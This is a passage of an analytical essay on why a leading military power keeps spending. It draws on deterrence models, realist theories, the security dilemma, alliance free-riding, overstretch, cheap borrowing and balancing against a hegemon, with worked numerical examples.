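The forces a leader buys must also last, since a challenger has no reason to stay away if they will soon be gone. But equipment that lasts takes less money each year to maintain at the same level. If a tenth of the leader's strength wears out annually, keeping it at 36 costs 3.6 a year. Pflueger and Yared (2025) also treat military strength as partly the accumulated result of past spending, in a model of two countries that can borrow to arm. The United States inherited a huge stock of weapons from the Cold War and could have deterred challengers for some time while spending much less on new weapons. Deterrence alone therefore does not explain a budget that stays at its old level.

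For a leader, spending too little may be worse than spending nothing. In the illustration with V = 100 and a = 1, a challenger spends 16 against a leader with strength of 4, and 25 against a leader with strength of 25. The challenger stops spending only when the leader's strength reaches 36. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the same pattern between a computer network's defender and its attacker. As the defender invests more, the attacker's effort first rises, then falls, and stops when the defender's investment reaches what the paper calls the price of deterrence.

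Visible forces can also provoke the challenge they are meant to prevent. Some critics of the 1992 draft feared that its tone would encourage other powers to catch up by buying advanced weapons. In the illustration, suppose the leader's strength makes a rival feel less safe, so that the rival values competing at 144 instead of 100. The floor then rises from 36 to 64, and a leader that has stopped at 36 faces a challenge.

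### Whether a challenger can wait

A firm considering a market, or a state considering a challenge, can wait until conditions improve. Waiting may be the obvious choice for a rising power, because its economy is growing and it can learn from the leader's technology. If the leader's technical lead shrinks from a = 2 to parity, the floor in the illustration doubles from 18 to 36. The leader has to spend more as its lead shrinks, while a challenger pays nothing to wait.

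Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, similarly predicted that the United States could sustain its dominant position for perhaps another decade, but not much longer, because new great powers were rising. China's later military growth broadly fits this forecast, though it doesn't show that deterrence failed. American spending may have delayed a challenge for years, and no one can observe how fast China would have armed against a weaker United States.

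*Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) uses a two-period model in which demand grows, so capacity that a firm does not yet need can be strategically useful. *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment in a strategic real options framework* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015) finds that a firm that can choose when to expand can deter entry through its timing instead of by building too much. A military leader might likewise spend early, before a rival has sunk money into shipyards and laboratories. Once the rival has sunk that money, F no longer affects its decision. With F at zero, V = 100 and a = 1, the floor rises from 36 to 100, so the leader would have to spend the full value of the prize to push the rival out again.

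### Whether nuclear deterrence is enough

Invading a country that has nuclear weapons is extremely dangerous, so a leader with a secure nuclear arsenal needs few other forces to protect its own territory from a great power. Much of the American military budget after 1991 looks unnecessary for that purpose, which is the one Powell models.

According to McCallion, a state can deter an adversary by convincing it that it can't achieve its goal or by threatening punishment that would outweigh the gains. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, but few governments would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons merely because a rival was building a larger navy. To prevent the buildup, a leader has to persuade the rival that a larger navy would not achieve much.

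Good intelligence and a believable threat of attack can replace some military spending. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses states that may arm in secret and opponents that may attack to stop them. A state has no reason to arm if the cost exceeds what it would gain from being stronger. Suppose arming would cost 16 and bring a gain of 30. If there is a 50% chance that the leader would discover the programme and destroy any gain, the expected gain drops to 15, which is less than the cost. Nuclear weapons also protect a challenger that already has them, because the threat of attack is then much harder to believe. A US Department of Defense annual report from the early 1990s stated that no country could mount a global military challenge to the United States, except with strategic nuclear forces.

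The less a challenger could still win, the less extra spending is worthwhile for the leader. In the illustration, if nuclear weapons reduced the prize from 100 to 49 by ruling out conquest of the leader, the spending floor would fall from 36 to 9. If the prize were 16, equal to the fixed cost, the floor would be zero. With conquest ruled out, the prize is mostly influence over other regions, and a leader that cared only about its own territory would have little reason to pay for that influence.

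## Why a leader's security needs can grow with its power

Few leading states have cared only about their own territory. Nineteenth-century Britain guarded sea lanes and colonies on several continents, and the United States has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia. If a state has more to protect as it grows stronger, its spending can rise even as every rival falls further behind. Some realists doubt that a state can ever be sure it has enough power. Other scholars argue that a stronger state acquires wider interests, or that it ends up paying for an international order that benefits everyone.

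### How much power is enough

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states want power mainly as a means to security, so a sensible state seeks enough power to be secure rather than as much as possible. A state that grows too strong frightens others into balancing against it. Scholars call this position defensive realism.

John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is the main statement of the rival position, offensive realism. Mearsheimer argues that no state can be sure what others intend now or will intend in the future, and that the safest position is to be too strong for anyone to threaten. But he thinks oceans make it nearly impossible to conquer distant regions, so the most a great power can realistically achieve is dominance of its own region, or regional hegemony. A regional hegemon then tries to prevent any other state from dominating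 another region, because such a state would be free to interfere in the hegemon's neighbourhood.

These positions predict different changes in spending as a leader's advantage grows. Under defensive realism, a leader's spending should fall towards a floor as its rivals weaken, since extra arms add little safety and may provoke opposition. Under offensive realism, a state keeps spending as long as it can widen its lead, at least until it dominates its region. After that, its spending should depend on whether a potential hegemon is rising in another region. If there is none, the leader can bring its troops home.

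The United States after 1991 fits neither prediction well. It already dominated its own region, and no state was close to dominating Europe or Asia. Mearsheimer expected American troops to leave Europe if no potential hegemon appeared there, and Waltz expected NATO to fade, but the troops and the alliance both remained. Waltz explained this kind of behaviour by arguing that a state with no rival to restrain it tends to take on too many tasks abroad and so weakens itself. His theory therefore implies that a leader should stop at some point but probably won't, which makes the theory hard to test against a budget.

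### The security dilemma

Defensive realists worry about excess power because of how other states respond to it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but a state that buys weapons for defence usually alarms its neighbours because it could also use them to attack.

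The British navy is one of Jervis's examples. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Germany built a large navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct, because Britain could already hold German colonies and trade hostage.

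A leader's spending can therefore create some of the threats that seem to justify it. Jervis expects this to happen more often when officials don't understand the dilemma. They treat money as the only drawback of more weapons and set their requirements too high. They also assume that everyone can see their peaceful intentions, so they take a rival's rearmament as proof of aggression. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty.

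Jervis also gives a reason for a strong state to relax. A state that is hard to destroy can wait to arm until it knows a threat is real. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and politically stable, so it could ignore minor wars on the Continent. By contrast, Austria, with strong powers on all sides, claimed a right to supervise its neighbours' domestic politics. If a large lead protects a state as the sea protected Britain, it should lower the state's spending on security.

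But unlike a sea, a lead also lets the leader threaten others. Jervis writes that when a state is safe because it is stronger than most, more vulnerable states grow apprehensive and arm. The leader then saves less on security than its lead would otherwise allow. How much less depends partly on technology, since forces that are useful only for defence do not alarm other states.

Officials also disagree about how much of a margin is enough. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the American margin was so large that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Supporters, judging the same margin, thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Jervis therefore treats the demand for security as partly subjective. Governments differ in how much they will give up for a little more safety and in whom they see as a threat,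 so two leaders with identical leads may spend very different amounts.

### Interests that widen with power

Robert Gilpin argues in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and stops when the costs of further change would equal the benefits. Growing power lowers the costs of each change, so the state attempts more of them.

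This does not settle whether total spending rises. Suppose a state could pursue ten objectives abroad, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and each costs the same to secure.

| Cost of each objective | Objectives worth pursuing | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2 | 17 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

As the state's power grows and the cost of each objective drops, its spending first rises because it pursues more objectives. Spending falls once few objectives remain and all of them are cheap. It would keep rising only if the state kept finding new objectives worth paying for.

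In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), a study of American foreign policy in the late nineteenth century, Fareed Zakaria argues that a state's interests grow with the resources its government can actually use, and that states tend to expand when they feel strong, not when they feel threatened. The United States was already rich in the decades after its Civil War, but its federal government was small and weak, and the country passed up many chances to expand. It became more ambitious once the government could draw on more of the country's wealth. A lead measured by GDP alone may therefore overstate how much a state's interests have grown.

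A stronger state may also see threats in places it once ignored. In 1978 Jervis described a cycle in which power brings commitments that require still more power to meet. A small state can back down in a distant quarrel without much harm, but when a great power does so, others may take it as a sign of weakness. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that those gateways were "getting further and further away from India".

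Jervis (2006), in *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, applies this reasoning to the United States. A hegemon that has established order in a large area feels threatened by whatever lies beyond it, and pushing the frontier outwards only creates a new one. Jervis points to Rome, which never established stable frontiers even though, or perhaps because, it had no equal. Britain set up trading posts in Africa and Asia and then expanded around them, partly because it had trouble keeping order nearby. For the United States, the frontier is ideological, and the countries beyond it are non-democracies. American interests also extend to the area around China, so almost any growth in China's regional influence harms those interests, though Jervis thinks the United States has few intrinsic interests there.

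*Unipolarity* (Jervis, 2009) argues that no state or plausible coalition can threaten a unipole's core security, but that the other things it values are not necessarily safe. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) summarises Jervis's reasons for expecting a unipole to remain restless: no one is strong enough to hold it back, its interests and fears both tend to grow with its relative capabilities, and people worry more about the future when they like the present.

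The timing of American policy supports only part of this argument. The United States had no equal throughout the 1990s, but Jervis describes its policy in that decade as conservative, with small interventions to reverse shocks such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It turned to preventive war and spreading democracy only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when its lead was about the same as the year before. Jervis partly attributes the change to the attacks, American political culture, and President George W. Bush's personality and religious conviction. American power made the wider ambitions possible, but it can't explain why the United States adopted them when it did.

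### Whether a leader needs its commitments

Many critics of American policy accept that the country's commitments have grown but deny that it needs them. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a smaller American military role, describes a dispute between "primacists" and "restrainers". Primacists want a balance of power in America's favour. Restrainers believe the United States already has abundant security and is overextended by its commitments abroad. They would reduce American forces overseas and have allies provide for their own defence.

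Restrainers think a growing lead raises spending only because governments use it to promise protection to more countries, and that a later government could promise less.

Jervis's own account of terrorism gives restrainers some support. He argues that terrorists can't do great damage unless they use nuclear weapons or deadly contagious diseases, and notes that fewer people died on September 11 than die in American car accidents in a month. In his view, terrorism seemed so threatening partly because larger dangers had disappeared. If people judge threats by comparison, the fear behind security spending may shrink much less than the danger does.

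Primacists can reply that commitments are much easier to make than to drop. Allies that have relied on American protection may have small armies, and rivals may read a withdrawal from one place as a sign of weakness elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect the commitments to last, but they don't show that the United States needed to make them. Predicting a leader's budget requires knowing how freely its government can abandon old promises. If it can do so easily, spending could fall sharply after an election even though the lead is unchanged.

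### Paying for the international order

Hegemonic stability theory gives another reason for a leader's high spending. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so severe partly because Britain could no longer lead the world economy and the United States would not. A leader in his sense keeps its market open to foreign goods in a slump, continues to lend abroad, and provides money to stop financial panics.

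Economists call such services public goods. It is hard to exclude anyone from them, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. Each country would therefore prefer to free ride by letting others pay, and the world may end up with too little of the good. A very large country gains so much from a stable order that it may pay for it anyway. Some scholars extend this reasoning to military goods such as open sea lanes and peace among allies.

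Ikenberry and colleagues describe two opposite ways such a leader might respond to losing its last rival. It might pay for more public goods, because it has greater means and can shape the whole world instead of one bloc. Or it might pay for fewer, because no competitor threatens it and it can force others to bear the costs. In the same collection of articles, Mastanduno finds both kinds of behaviour in American economic policy, since the United States maintained the system and also used its position for its own benefit. The theory therefore explains why a leader's spending might be high, but it does not predict whether a larger lead would raise it.

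### Why the largest ally pays the most

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser gave a more exact version of the free-riding argument in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They assume that allies share the benefit of defence, so a missile that deters an attack on one ally deters attacks on the others too. Suppose a unit of defence costs 1 and each ally values the alliance's total defence, G, at v·ln G. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The next unit is worth v/G to an ally, so the ally keeps buying until G = v, when the next unit is worth only what it costs.

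A large ally with v = 9 therefore wants 9 units, and a small one with v = 3 wants only 3. Once the large ally has bought 9, the small ally values another unit at only a third of its cost, so the large ally pays for all 9 and the small one pays nothing.

| Large ally's v | Small ally's v | Large ally pays | Small ally pays | Total that would serve both best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
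| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |

In the first row the two allies are equal, and an even split is only one possible outcome. The last column includes the benefit to both allies, whereas each ally counts only its own benefit when it decides alone. The alliance always buys too little, even though its leader pays for everything.

As the leader's v triples from 3 to 9, its spending rises sixfold. If v is a tenth of each country's economy, the leader's burden, meaning the share of its economy that it spends, doubles from 5% to 10% when it overtakes its ally, then stays at 10% however large its lead becomes.

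Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger NATO members tended to devote a bigger share of their national income to defence in 1964. That matches the prediction, though the United States also had commitments outside NATO that would produce the same pattern. More direct evidence comes from a 2004 conference paper by the political scientist David Lake, which Daniel Nexon discusses in *The Security Benefits of Hegemony* (Duck of Minerva, 2005). Lake found that states in more hierarchical relationships with the United States spent less on their own defence than they otherwise would have. Nexon sees some problems in how Lake classified these relationships but suspects that Lake is right.

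Real allies seldom pay nothing, partly because one ally's spending only partly protects the others. An army stationed in Germany, for example, does little for Portugal. If each dollar one ally spends is worth only 20 cents to the other, the allies with v = 9 and v = 3 pay 8.75 and 1.25. The small ally stops paying only if each dollar the large ally spends is worth at least a third of a dollar to it. Nuclear deterrence probably covers allies more fully than coastal patrols do, so the type of forces a leader buys affects how much its allies contribute.

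Allies can also compensate a leader in ways that don't appear in their military budgets, such as offering it bases, supporting its policies or lending to it cheaply.

### Objections to hegemonic stability theory

Critics question whether the leader's services are public goods. Joanne Gowa, one of the two scholars behind the deterrence argument about American spending, objected in 1989 that a leader can exclude other countries from many of these services. A group of trading partners can keep its tariffs high for outsiders, and a promise to defend Japan does not protect Vietnam. A leader that can exclude countries can also charge them for access, so its security spending would partly be an investment it expects to recover.

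Duncan Snidal and Robert Keohane argued that order doesn't require a single leader, because a few medium-sized states can also gain enough to provide it together. Suppose three allies each have v = 3. If each acts alone, they buy 3 units in total. If they agree to pay for 3 units each, they get 9, as many as a single leader with v = 9 would buy, and all three are better off. Each would still gain by letting the other two pay, but Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states may be able to prevent this if they deal with one another repeatedly and can monitor each other's actions.

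Keohane and John Ikenberry also argue that institutions can outlast the power that created them, because members benefit from them and alternatives are hard to set up. A leader might then spend heavily while building an order and less while maintaining it, even if its lead stayed the same.

The historical evidence is thin because it comes mainly from Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Duck of Minerva also cautions against judging the theory by total world military spending, because the relevant comparison is with what countries would have spent without a hegemon, which nobody can observe. In the early 2000s, most of the increase in world military spending came from the United States itself.

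### Overstretch

A leader that keeps acquiring commitments may eventually be unable to afford them. Gilpin argued that once a dominant state stops expanding, the cost of maintaining its position tends to grow faster than its economy. Its military techniques spread to others, its allies free ride, and its people come to prefer consumption to the investment that made the country strong. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) popularized a similar argument as "imperial overstretch". An overstretched state has more interests and obligations than it can defend at once, and its military spending takes money from the investment its future power depends on.

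Expansion does not always lead to overstretch. In a simple model, a leader's territory is a circle, its resources grow with its area, and its defence costs grow with the length of its border. If the radius doubles, resources quadruple while defence costs only double, so the share of resources spent on defence falls by half. But distant borders are harder to supply. If the cost per mile of border also doubles, that share stays the same. It rises only if the cost per mile grows faster than the radius, or if the new land is poor. Overstretch therefore depends on whether the last commitments a leader takes on cost more than they bring in.

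Overstretch also reverses the usual cause and effect, because high spending eventually shrinks the lead. The burden should therefore be heaviest late in a leader's dominance, when its economy has slowed but its obligations remain. A Miami Herald column cites a related rule from the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that a great power is past its peak once it spends more on interest than on its military. The column gives Spain, France and Britain as examples.

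The American case does not fit simple versions of the theory well. Kennedy's book appeared when many scholars believed the United States was in relative decline, but four years later the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2002 Kennedy wrote of American primacy that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power" (quoted in Ikenberry and colleagues). The United States was then spending a much smaller share of its GDP on the military than in the 1950s and 1960s. The theory may still describe what happens over a longer period, but it gives no date by which the costs should weaken the leader, so it is hard to refute.

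### When dominance makes borrowing cheaper

Dominance may also help a country pay to stay dominant. In *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege*, Pflueger and Yared (2025) argue that investors lend at lower interest rates to the country they expect to win a war, and that the country can spend the extra money on arms. "Exorbitant privilege" is a common name for America's ability to borrow large sums in its own currency at low interest rates.

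They support this with three historical patterns. First, the country with the strongest military has tended to borrow at the lowest rates. This advantage passed from the Netherlands to Britain around the time French armies invaded the Netherlands in 1795, and from Britain to the United States during the period of the two world wars. Second, the advantage grows with international tension. From 1980 to 2023, the gap between average interest rates in five other rich countries and American rates had a 45% correlation with a newspaper-based index of geopolitical risk. Third, countries that lose wars tend to repay their lenders in devalued money. In the ten years after the Second World War, inflation averaged 33% a year in four defeated countries and 4% in the United States.

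Two changes of leader provide very little evidence about cause and effect, since trade and industry shifted at roughly the same times. Investors can also misjudge who will win. German imperial bonds did better than British ones for about five years before the First World War, which Germany lost. Pflueger and Yared count this as consistent with their theory, because lenders respond to which side they expect to win.

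Their model has two countries with equal tax revenue, and each borrows up to a limit set by how costly it would be to default. A war may break out in any period, and the loser does not repay. Both countries put all the money they raise into arms. In equilibrium, the gap between their military spending, m1 − m2, equals the gap between what they raise from lenders:

m1 − m2 = K(2w − 1)

Here w is the first country's chance of winning a war. K, a shorthand for several terms in their equation, is the extra amount that a country certain to win could raise compared with one certain to lose. It rises with the borrowing limit, the risk of war, and the value investors place on being repaid in wartime. The chance of winning depends in turn on the spending gap and on A, the first country's advantage in geography or technology:

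w = 1/(1 + e^−(A + m1 − m2))

Each equation feeds into the other. Solving them together for K = 1 gives these results.

| Leader's built-in advantage (A) | Chance of winning if spending were equal | Spending gap | Chance of winning with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.69 | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.99 | 99% |

A stronger leader spends more, but each increase in its lead raises its spending by less, because lenders are already almost sure it would win. The two countries' combined spending stays constant in the model, so half of the gap in their spending comes from the leader spending more and half from its rival spending less.

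The same loop can make dominance fragile. Suppose K is 3 and the countries are identical, with A = 0. If lenders expect the first country to win, it can outspend the second by 2.58, which raises its chance of winning to 93% and bears out their expectation. The same would happen for the second country if lenders expected it to win, so a change in their expectations could reverse the lead. A lead based on geography makes such a reversal less likely, but a greater capacity to borrow makes it more likely.

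Pflueger and Yared extend the model to weapons that accumulate over time. If a tenth of them wear out each period and A is still 0, the outcome depends on K. When K is below 0.2, neither country can stay ahead. When K is between 0.2 and 2, the country that starts ahead extends its lead and loses it only through defeat in war. When K is above 2, lenders' expectations can decide in peacetime which country will dominate, as long as neither is already far ahead. Those expectations can end the dominance of a country with a large stock of weapons only if weapons wear out much faster.

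Pflueger and Yared assume that losing a war is so terrible that governments spend every available dollar on arms, so their model leaves open how much a leader would choose to spend. They acknowledge that when a government has money to spare, the amount it borrows has no effect on its military spending in the model. A real government with cheap credit could cut taxes or raise pensions instead of buying more arms.

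CFR's *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* warns that continued increases in military spending could also push up borrowing costs unless they come with faster economic growth, higher revenue or cuts elsewhere. It reports that military spending rose in 2025 by 14% in Europe and 8.1% in Asia. A leader that rearms may pay more to borrow than it did before, even if it still borrows more cheaply than its rivals.

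## How rivals balance against a leader, and what that costs it

The cost of staying ahead also depends on how other states react to the leader. As its power grows, they judge how dangerous it has become and may arm, ally against it, obstruct it without using force, or give way. The leader then adjusts its own spending, which may prompt a further response.

The more strongly rivals respond to a leader's buildup, the more strength the leader has to add to widen its margin. Suppose that for every unit of strength the leader adds, its opponents together add k units. The leader's margin over them then widens by only 1 − k units, so it has to add 10/(1 − k) units to widen the margin by 10.

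| Opponents' response (k) | Strength the leader must add to gain a margin of 10 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 1 or more | no amount is enough |

Let k be the strength that opponents add for each unit the leader adds. A negative k means that some opponents change sides as the leader grows. When k is high, the leader gains little advantage for the money it spends on extra strength. A leader that insists on a fixed margin spends more anyway, while one that recognises the poor return may stop adding strength. Theories of balancing differ mainly over how large k is and whether it changes as the lead grows.

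### Balancing against power or against threat

Waltz's balance of power theory, which holds that states balance against one that grows too strong, implies a high k. *Bandwagoning for Profit*, a 1994 article by Randall Schweller, quotes Waltz as writing that "in international politics, success leads to failure."

Waltz sometimes seems to mean that most states will try to balance, and sometimes only that a balance of power will result. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, prefers to judge balancing by the result. Many small states sided with France during the Napoleonic Wars, and Austria fought it almost alone in 1809, but Austria, Britain and Russia were strong enough to endanger France repeatedly. A leader deciding how much to spend should therefore care more about the strength of the states that resist it than about their number.

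Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not just power. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states balanced far more often than they sided with the more threatening power. His theory also explains why Western Europe allied with the United States against the weaker Soviet Union during the Cold War, since the Soviet army was much closer.

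If Walt is right, a leader can lower k without giving up strength, for example by buying forces that are poorly suited to conquest. But his theory gives the four factors no fixed weights, which makes it hard to test. *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners* (Campbell, 2014), an undergraduate thesis, argues from American offensive power and its use in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya that Walt's theory predicts a great deal of balancing against the United States. Someone who gave more weight to the oceans on either side of the country could predict very little under the same theory. Colin Elman, whom Monteiro cites, thinks a large enough lead overrides the other factors, so a unipole seems threatening wherever it is and whatever it intends.

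### The choices open to weaker states

Building up one's own forces, or internal balancing, takes years, so the leader usually has time to notice it. Forming an alliance, or external balancing, can change the balance of power within weeks, but an alliance can also fall apart quickly.

In soft balancing, states use diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to make it harder for the leader to act, without trying to match its forces. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, so the United States had to send a division meant for the northern front through Kuwait.

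Campbell describes a slower response called economic prebalancing. A dissatisfied state that can't yet match the leader avoids provoking it and builds up its own economy first. The leader's military margin may then look safe while the rival gains the means to challenge it later.

Other states bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger power. Some do this out of fear, but Schweller argues that many hope to gain something. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when Germany had almost defeated France, because Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils. A threatened state can also pass the buck by leaving the balancing to others. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another country would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany.

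### Why balancing may fail

Rivals can free ride on one another, just as allies do. Suppose three rivals would each gain 10 if a coalition restrained the leader. Joining reduces a rival's gain by 4, and any two rivals are enough to form the coalition. Once two have joined, the third gains 10 by staying out and only 6 by joining. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and if all three wait, no coalition forms.

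Now suppose the leader grows until it takes all three rivals to restrain it. None can free-ride any longer, but any one of them can break the coalition by staying out. The leader can therefore prevent the coalition by offering one rival concessions worth slightly more than 6, perhaps in trade or protection. When two rivals were enough, the leader had to win over two of them, with concessions worth more than 12 in total, because if only one stayed out, the third would take its place. In this example, a larger lead halves the concessions needed to divide the opposition.

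Catching up without allies is also expensive. Suppose the leader has military strength of 100 and its rival has 40, and a tenth of each side's equipment wears out every year. Maintaining current strength costs the leader 10 a year and the rival 4. To reach 100 in ten years, the rival has to spend about 13 a year, more than three times its maintenance cost. If the leader responds by spending 1 more each year, the rival also has to spend 1 more, usually from a smaller economy.

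The rival may also alarm its neighbours long before it can match the leader. William Wohlforth, whose work on unipolarity began the debate over whether a lead can be too large to balance, considers this a major American advantage. The United States has no great power nearby, while any challenger in Europe or Asia has several strong neighbours that might arm against it.

### A lead too large to balance

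Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that once a leader's advantage passes some threshold, these obstacles make balancing futile. If allies coordinated perfectly, a leader would need more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities to be safe from a coalition of all the others. But allies disagree, delay and distrust one another, so a leader can be safe with less than half.

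The effect of these costs is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let s be the leader's share of all capabilities and e the fraction of its combined strength that a coalition can actually use. The coalition can match the leader only if e(1 − s) is at least s, so the leader is out of reach once its share exceeds

s = e/(1 + e)

The threshold is 50% if the coalition can use all its strength, 44% if it can use 80% of it, and 33% if it can use only half.

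Fiammenghi combines Wohlforth's argument with Waltz's in what he calls the security curve. As a state grows stronger, its chance of survival first rises, because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Once it holds around a third of the military capabilities in the system, more power makes it less safe. Its allies already have enough protection and begin to worry more about its control over them. Some leave, and neutral states join its opponents. Once it holds around 45%, balancing becomes hopeless, the remaining opponents give way, and the leader's security rises again.

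Some European history fits the middle part of this curve. By Fiammenghi's account, France was safer around 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, than in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe. Germany was also safer in 1887, at the centre of Bismarck's alliances, than in 1908, when it was much stronger. The curve may also explain why nobody stopped the United States as it rose. The Soviet Union roughly balanced it for decades, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States moved past the dangerous range before other states could respond.

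The two percentages are much less certain than the general idea. Fiammenghi takes the lower figure from Jack Levy and William Thompson's research on Europe, and calls it preliminary. The upper figure is the one Thompson gives for a nearly unipolar system, not a measurement of the point at which balancing stops.

The leader's position on the curve also depends on which states one counts. On SIPRI's figures for 2025, the United States accounts for a third of world military spending, which would place it at the start of the dangerous range. Its share of combined US and Chinese spending is 74%. The world figure probably understates how secure the United States is, since many of the other large spenders are its allies. The two-country figure leaves out Russia, and Fiammenghi thinks the lower threshold should be higher when there are only two great powers.

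Wohlforth also expected that for many decades no state could challenge the United States in any of the underlying elements of power. China's growth has made that look too confident, since its economy has been larger than America's since the mid-2010s after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. China's military budget has also risen, but since 2016 it has only kept pace with the economy. A state straining to offset a rival would probably have raised the share of its economy spent on the military, so economic growth may explain as much of the increase as internal balancing does.

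### What past leaders faced

Past coalitions suggest that k depends heavily on the kind of power a leader has. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but did not balance against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominating the wider world.

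*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares coalitions in Europe with those in the global maritime system over five centuries. At sea, a greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. On this evidence, k is high for a leader with a large army close to other great powers, and may be negative for one that relies on its navy.

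Fiammenghi objects that the maritime data include Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers, although neither came close enough to hegemony for rivals to need a coalition to stop it. Without those two, the evidence comes mostly from Britain and the United States. Water separated both from most other great powers, so it is hard to tell whether their navies or their distance made them less alarming. But the finding fits Britain's choices in the nineteenth century, when it kept a strong navy and an army too small to conquer anyone in Europe.

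Outside Europe, leaders have often overcome their rivals. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues conclude from eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years that international systems show no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC. Rivals often failed to cooperate, or could not carry out the reforms they needed to match the leader.

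Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that a balance of power always returns, but too few to show how often it does. Many ancient leading states also grew by conquest and could use the soldiers and taxes of the states they defeated. A modern leading state can rarely do this. Monteiro calls territorial conquest a daunting task in an age of nationalism, and nuclear weapons make it harder still. The ancient record therefore supports Wohlforth's point that balancing is difficult better than it supports his claim that a modern lead will last.

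In *World Politics* (1958), A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory, which holds that peace is safest when one state is clearly ahead and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level. This is the reverse of the usual argument for a balance of power. Moul examines Europe's great powers between 1815 and 1939 and also concludes that parity encourages war, but his reason is that power is hard to measure precisely, so when two states are nearly equal, each can believe it would win. On either account, a leader has the most reason to spend on security when its lead is disappearing.

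Some realists predict that rivals will balance against a leader, while others predict that its dominance will last. Fiammenghi notes that if realism includes both predictions, any outcome confirms it. A threshold theory avoids this problem only if scholars can say in advance where the threshold is.

### The dispute over soft balancing

Robert Pape and T.V. Paul argued in 2005 that other powers had begun soft balancing against the United States. According to Campbell's summary, Pape thought that no single state could match American power, and that the difficulty of acting together hindered a military coalition. He thought diplomatic cooperation would help states trust one another, and that their opposition would probably intensify if the United States kept acting alone. Much of the evidence came from French, German and Russian opposition to the invasion of Iraq.

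Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied the same year in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*. They examined Russia's partnerships with China and India, its nuclear assistance to Iran, the European Union's defence plans and the opposition to the Iraq war. In each case they found other motives more convincing than a wish to restrain American power. Russian arms manufacturers, for example, needed foreign customers because orders at home had collapsed. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander added that soft balancing is hard to distinguish from ordinary diplomatic friction.

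Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing here. To show that states were balancing, Pape and Paul needed evidence of behaviour that trade, regional disputes and domestic politics would not have produced anyway. But the leader's budget depends less on other states' motives than on the effects of their actions. Turkey made the invasion of Iraq harder, whatever its reasons, but the American-led forces still overthrew the Iraqi government in three weeks. Soft balancing seems to have raised the cost of particular operations without forcing the United States to build a larger military.

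### Weak states that arm against a unipole

Monteiro accepts that no great power can balance a unipole without ending unipolarity, but he expects some weaker states to arm anyway. He distinguishes major powers, which can deter even the unipole, from minor powers, which can't. His major powers, which include every nuclear-armed state except the United States, can usually accommodate the unipole because their survival is not in doubt.

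Accommodating the unipole is riskier for a minor power that is hostile to it or to one of its regional allies. Such a state also has no other great power to turn to. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A state in this position has to protect itself, and the surest way is to acquire nuclear weapons that would survive an attack.

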